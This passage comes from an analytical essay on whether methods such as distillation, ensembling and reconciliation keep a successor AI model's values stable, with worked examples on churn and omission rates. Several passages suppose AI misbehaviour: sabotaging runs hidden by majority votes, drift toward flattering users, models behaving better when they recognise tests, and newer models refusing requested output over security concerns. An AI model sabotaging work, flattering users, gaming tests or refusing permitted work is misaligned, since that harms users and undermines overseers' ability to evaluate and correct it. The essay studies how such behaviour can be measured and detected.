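where V is the person's own estimate of the rewards still to come, which may be wrong. They prove that a reward function which explains the person's choices in this way also captures the person's goals, even if the beliefs behind V are false. The proof assumes that a reward function can represent the goals, and that all the choices follow from one consistent picture of the future. In practice, a few choices may not be enough. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes that a handful of actions often fits several combinations of preferences, false beliefs and biases.

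A developer can ask AI models for their forecasts directly. Suppose a discount for rural customers would cost the internet company in the earlier example $200,000 a year in profit. The predecessor forecasts that the discount would connect 500 more households, at $400 each, while the successor forecasts 2,000, at $100 each. The predecessor values a connection at up to $150 in lost profit, and the successor at up to $300. The predecessor therefore recommends against the discount, and the successor recommends it.

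The company now tries the discount in some randomly chosen towns and estimates from the results how many households the discount would connect overall. Both models then use this estimate.

| Households connected | Cost per household | Predecessor (limit $150) | Successor (limit $300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $400 | Against | Against |
| 1,000 | $200 | Against | For |
| 2,000 | $100 | For | For |

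If the answer is 500 or 2,000, the evidence settles the dispute about the discount. If it is 1,000, the models agree on every fact and still recommend different things, and more data about households would not help. Even when the models make the same recommendation, their limits still differ, so they will disagree again the next time a connection costs between $150 and $300. A developer who tests them only on cheaper or more expensive cases will not notice this.

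Further evidence might narrow the gap between the limits too. The successor may set a higher limit because it expects internet access to raise children's later earnings, and researchers can study whether it does. But the models may eventually agree on all the effects and still differ over how much a poor family's gain should count against the owners' loss. The stress test did not record the models' forecasts, so its results can't be used to tell how many of the 70,000 splits were of this kind.

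To measure the remaining difference, a developer can give both models the same facts, vary the cost per household, and record the cost at which each model stops recommending the discount. The developer should repeat this with different wordings and formats. If a change of format moves the predecessor's limit from $150 to $300, the gap between the two models may not be a difference in values.

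## Would these methods make a successor more stable, or only make it look so?

Companies regularly replace the models they use for advertising, recommendations and credit decisions, so engineers have some experience with a simpler version of this problem. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the expected share of cases on which the old and new models give different answers. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. If the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes one case in a hundred, churn is 1%. If the two models are never wrong on the same case, churn is 19%, because the new model fixes all of the old one's errors (10% of cases) and makes new ones on another 9%.

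Churn disrupts users and software that rely on the old model's answers. It also makes improvements harder to verify, so removing pointless changes can make real ones easier to see. If a new model is one percentage point more accurate than the old one and churn is 1%, every changed answer is an improvement, and people need to check only about ten to establish that the new model is better. If the gain is the same but churn is 19%, only 10 in 19 changes are improvements, and people have to check almost 1,000.

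### Imitating the old model

Cormier and colleagues reduced churn by altering the training labels. The new model learned from a mixture of the correct label and the old model's output where the old model was right, and from a weakened version of the correct label where the old model was wrong. In tests with three datasets and three types of model, churn fell in all nine cases, usually by about 20% and at most by 46%.

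In one test on Twitter activity data, churn fell by 30%, and the chance that checking 100 changed answers would confirm the improvement rose from 42% to 87%. But in another test, which used random forests to predict the popularity of news articles, the update's gain in accuracy shrank from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points because the method suppressed some useful changes along with the pointless ones.

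*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) used distillation, training new models partly on the correct labels and partly on the old model's probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this lowered churn from 52% to 29% with no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary retraining. Churn was so high to begin with because the old models had learned from only 1,000 images.

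They also proved what the best possible forecast looks like if a developer limits churn (measured by how far the probabilities move). It is

h = λp + (1 − λ)g,

where p is the true probability, g is the old model's forecast, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the limit gets stricter. Suppose half of a group of borrowers default, the old model forecast 30%, and λ is 0.25. The new forecast is then 35%, so three quarters of the old error remains. If a developer applied this method to values, p would be whatever standard the training data expressed, and the successor would end up somewhere between that standard and its predecessor's habits.

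### Averaging within each generation

Ensembles reduce churn without imitating the old model. In *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, Bahri and Jiang (2021) trained the same networks repeatedly on six classification tasks. On a house-number recognition task, two single models disagreed on 14.6% of images, while two five-model ensembles disagreed on 6.6%. Ensembling also raised accuracy from 86.6% to 90.3%. Across the six tasks, ensembles cut disagreement by 51% to 76%, using about five times the compute of a single model.

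According to *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), earlier research found that much of this benefit comes from the ensembles' higher accuracy and only some from their lower variance. This matters for values because voting cannot be expected to improve accuracy where no answer is clearly correct. But lower variance can also help a great deal. On Bahri and Jiang's phishing website detection task, ensembles cut disagreement by three quarters even though they were slightly less accurate than single models.

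*ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) studied updates between different network designs. Its method trains eight copies of a network with different seeds, then trains one more copy to match the eight copies' average scores for the most likely classes. The developer deploys only this last copy, and repeats the process for every generation. The table shows the results of replacing ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with the larger ResNet-50. "New errors" is the share of all images that the old model classified correctly and the new one did not.

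| Method | Error of the new model | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.7% | 4.30% |
| New model imitates the old one, especially where it was right | 26.3% | 2.90% |
| Eight-model ensembles in both generations | 22.4% | 1.95% |
| ELODI in both generations | 23.1% | 2.11% |

Distilling each generation's own ensemble thus gave nearly the full benefit of the ensembles while running only one model. Imitating the old model prevented fewer new errors and made the new model less accurate. Across two successive updates, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, ELODI roughly halved the rate of new errors between every pair of models, from about 4% to about 2%.

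The theory behind the method also explains why some new errors remain. Take a single image, and suppose that runs of the old recipe give it an average score μ₁ with variance σ₁², while runs of the new recipe give it an average score μ₂ with variance σ₂². If each generation averages m runs, the difference between the two ensembles has

mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance (σ₁² + σ₂²)/m.

Larger ensembles shrink the variance but do not change the mean difference. In the experiments, two very large ensembles of the same design gave almost identical answers, while new errors between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 ensembles levelled off above zero as the ensembles grew. Averaging within each generation therefore removes the differences caused by chance but not those caused by the recipes.

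Training a successor to imitate its predecessor changes the mean difference itself. When Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to match an ensemble of the old design instead of one of its own design, the rate of new errors barely changed (2.06% instead of 2.18%), but the overall error rose from 23.2% to 26.8%, so the new network lost the advantage of its better design.

### Updates of language models

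Newer language models also make mistakes that their predecessors did not. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same prompts and had them grade how well a passage answers a search query. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that the older version had graded correctly.

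The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. On one of the two datasets, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered the share of matching grades from 56% to 36% with one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% with the other. When Yu and colleagues repeated the grading with the Gemini Flash models, overall scores hardly changed, so randomness in the answers does not explain the differences between those versions. The differences could still come from randomness in training, because each version is a single released model.

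Updates may change a model's behaviour most where the prompt doesn't specify it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that the models got worse at meeting a requirement in 22.9% of cases. Declines of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that are easy to skim. Users rarely tell a model to be honest, so updates may change its honesty in the same way.

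*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) comes closer to behaviour that is relevant to values. In a small manual test with incomplete data, Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output, while Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. The difference could reflect a change in caution between generations, but the models also differ in size, and the test was too small to separate the two explanations.

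Some of these changes are predictable. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, trained several near-equal models on lending and census data and marked the cases on which they disagreed. They then updated the training data and checked which predictions changed. Marked cases accounted for 73–91% of the changes after a small update, but only 44–68% after a large one. If the same holds for values, comparing today's training runs would miss many of the changes that a major new training recipe brings.

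None of these experiments measured whether a successor kept its predecessor's values. No published experiment appears to have applied ensembling, distillation or reconciliation to that problem, so the case for using them rests on analogy and arithmetic.

### Five designs

A developer who wants a stable successor could use these methods in at least five ways.

| Design | What it stabilises | What it can hide | What it costs |
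|---|---|---|---|
| Release one of several runs | Nothing, unless the developer picks a typical run | Bad runs, if the developer reports only the released one | Several training runs, one model in use |
| Deploy the ensemble | Answers across reruns of the recipe | Behaviour found in a minority of runs | Several training runs, several models in use |
| Distil the ensemble into one model | Nearly the same as the ensemble | The same, and also any disagreement on new cases | Several training runs and a further one, one model in use |
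| Reconcile successor with predecessor | Answers across generations | Real changes, including improvements | Outcomes or another standard, and usually both models in use |
| Escalate cases where the two disagree | Decisions on disputed cases, if reviewers are consistent | Errors that both models make | Both models in use, and reviewers' time |

Training several runs and releasing one at random does not reduce expected churn. Watson-Daniels and colleagues proved that any two runs of the same randomised recipe have the same expected churn relative to a given later model. The developer can do better by testing the runs and releasing the one closest to their average. The proof holds only for a fixed later model, so it does not cover a successor that the developer builds by training the released run further.

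Ensembling can only reduce how much a successor varies between runs of its own training recipe. If the predecessor was a single unusual run, the successor may still differ from it greatly. ELODI has the same limitation, and works less well if the developer trained the old model in the ordinary way.

Escalating disagreements to a reviewer works only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the predecessor leaves a known problem out of 10% of its reports and the successor out of 14%, and a reviewer who sees a disagreement always corrects it. If the omissions are independent, the models disagree on 21% of reports, and 1.4% still omit a problem after review. If the successor leaves the problem out of the same 10% of reports as the predecessor and another 4%, they disagree on only 4%, and 10% still omit a problem after review. The second pair looks more consistent and needs fewer reviewers,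 but about seven times as many of its reports still omit a problem.

Escalation takes less human time if risky cases go back to the old model instead of to a person. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), Sheng and Lu looked for ways to identify such cases in six updates of open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, the new model's confidence best predicted which correct answers would become wrong after an update. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to an answer helped more often.

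No measure worked best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely helped. Sheng and Lu show in a proof of concept that a developer could send the riskiest cases back to the old model. They tested only questions that have correct answers. For a question about values, the developer would first have to decide that the predecessor's answer should be the fallback.

### A shift of four percentage points

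Suppose again that models trained with the predecessor's recipe omit known problems from 10% of their reports on average, and models trained with the successor's recipe omit them from 14%. For both recipes, the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The developer tests each model on enough reports to measure its rate precisely.

The expected gap is four points, but with one run of each recipe its standard error is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, the successor will look better than the predecessor 24% of the time, even though its recipe is worse. With eight runs of each, the standard error falls to 4 × √(2/8), or 2 points, and the successor will look better only about 2% of the time.

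With eight runs of each recipe, the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about half the time, even if the developer knows the spread between runs. Sixteen runs of each would raise this to about 80%. Every additional run makes the shift easier to detect, because averaging runs within a generation reduces the noise without changing the underlying average.

Now suppose the developer has one model from each generation and corrects the successor to match the predecessor wherever their test reports differ. This removes the gap, but it would also have done so if the gap had come from chance or if the successor had been the better model. The successor now matches one run of the old recipe, which could easily have a rate of 6% or 14% instead of 10%. And if the correction works only on reports like those in the test, the successor may still omit more problems elsewhere,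 but the test will no longer show it.

Using evidence as the standard would give a better result. Project records may show which problems a model knew about, and training on these records could lower both models' omission rates below 10%, which would be a real improvement. The developer could keep the information about the shift by recording the gap before making any corrections.

The Reconcile algorithm could also miss the shift entirely. Suppose the extra omissions all come from 4% of reports, on which the successor always leaves out a problem and the predecessor never does. If the user accepts large disagreements on up to 5% of cases, Reconcile stops at once and treats the models as agreeing.

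### Two generations with the same average

An average can also be stable while the risk changes. Suppose a developer trains ten runs in each of two generations:

- In generation A, two runs misbehave on 60% of prompts and the other eight never do.
- In generation B, all ten runs misbehave on 12% of prompts, each on its own random selection.

The average rate is 12% in both. A majority vote hides the misbehaviour in both, too. In generation A, at most two of the ten models misbehave on any prompt, so they always lose the vote. In generation B, six or more models misbehave together on only about 0.04% of prompts. (If all ten misbehaved on the same prompts, the vote would change nothing and the ensemble would misbehave on 12%.)

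The difference matters if the developer releases a single run. A random run from generation A has a 20% chance of misbehaving on most prompts and otherwise never misbehaves, while any run from generation B misbehaves on 12% of prompts. Generation A is riskier if users can work around an occasional fault but not a constant one.

Generation A is also much easier to fix. If tests resemble ordinary use, 20 prompts are enough to expose a bad run almost every time, and the developer can release one of the other eight. In generation B, the developer will not find a good run by testing more of them, and so has to change the recipe or keep using the vote. The developer cannot tell these situations apart from the average or the vote, but can from the ten separate results, whose standard deviation is 24 points in generation A and zero in generation B.

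Distillation makes generation A worse in one respect. If a language model were trained to reproduce the ten runs' average probabilities and sampled its answers from them, it would misbehave on about 12% of prompts. The developer would have replaced a one-in-five chance of a very bad model with a certainty of a moderately bad one, when simple testing could have found a model that never misbehaves. Distilling the majority's answers instead would avoid this, but it would also hide the minority's behaviour.

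### Protection and concealment

There are good reasons to stabilise a successor. If two runs of a recipe differ in honesty only because of the random seed, nobody chose that difference or has a reason to defend it. Evidence about one run is a weak guide to the next, but evidence about a large ensemble is a better guide to other ensembles built the same way. If the ensemble itself answers users, its stability is real. For example, users of generation A's ensemble never receive the answers of the two bad runs.

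A successor can look more stable than it is when the developer tests one system and releases another. A developer could report that generation A's ensemble never misbehaves, then release one of its members to save computing costs. The report would be true, but the released model would have a one-in-five chance of misbehaving on most prompts. Reconciliation can mislead in a similar way, because it removes the disagreement that the developer might later use to check whether the successor's values have changed.

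**Rare harmful behaviour.** Suppose one training run in 50 produces a model that sabotages its work. An ensemble of ten has an 18% chance of containing such a model, and the other nine will normally outvote it. This protects users, as consensus sampling can when it rejects outputs that only one model would produce. But a developer who looks only at the result of the vote won't learn that the training method can produce saboteurs, and may use it again for a system that acts alone.

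The minority can also be right. If nine models approve a report and the tenth correctly objects that it conceals a fault, the vote discards the most valuable answer. Developers can reduce both problems by recording each member's answers and having people examine unusual dissent. This takes time and requires the members to still exist, so a developer who distils an ensemble should keep the original models for testing.

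**Shared drift.** Imitating the predecessor can make a gradual change in values harder to notice. Suppose the first model flatters users in 10% of conversations, and new training data alone would produce a model that does so in 50%. The developer limits churn in every update, so each successor moves a quarter of the way from its predecessor toward what the new data alone would produce. By the formula of Jiang and colleagues, the rate rises to 20%, 27.5%, 33%, 37% and 41% over five updates. No update changes the rate by more than ten points, so each would pass a test that allows changes of that size.

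The developer could detect this drift by comparing each successor with the first model as well as with its immediate predecessor. But this would make the first model's mistakes the standard for all later models. Averaging more runs would make the drift easier to measure but would not stop it, because every run learns from the same data.

**Loss of useful choice.** Multiplicity also has benefits. Ganesh and colleagues point out that when many models are equally accurate, developers can choose one that is fairer, more robust or easier to interpret. In generation A, choosing a well-behaved run gives a better single model than distilling the average. They also note that deliberate variation can prevent one system's mistakes from affecting the same people everywhere. If one bank's model wrongly rejects an applicant, another bank may still approve the loan, but not if all banks use the same ensemble.

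A developer who chooses among runs may pick a model that was merely lucky in the tests. Suppose ten runs all misbehave on 12% of prompts, and the developer tests each on a different random set of 100. The lowest measured rate will be about 7% on average, although no run is better than the others. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen model again on new prompts. Retesting does not help if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Selection may then favour the runs that are best at recognising tests.

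In the eight-run comparison, the developer repeats all of training, including the expensive pretraining. Pretraining once and repeating only the later stages would be much cheaper, but the comparison would then leave out variation between pretraining runs.

This can make the result look far more certain than it is. Suppose that pretraining and the later stages each contribute half of the variance between runs in the omission example. If the developer fine-tunes eight copies of one pretrained model in each generation, the true standard error of the gap is about 4.2 points instead of 2.0. But the developer sees only the variation among those copies and would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points. A four-point gap would then look like strong evidence that the recipe's effect had changed, even though a different pretraining seed could easily have produced it.

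The problem is smaller if both generations start from the same pretrained model, because its peculiarities affect both and partly cancel out. Developers can also estimate how much pretraining contributes by repeating it with much smaller models, although the contribution may differ at full size.
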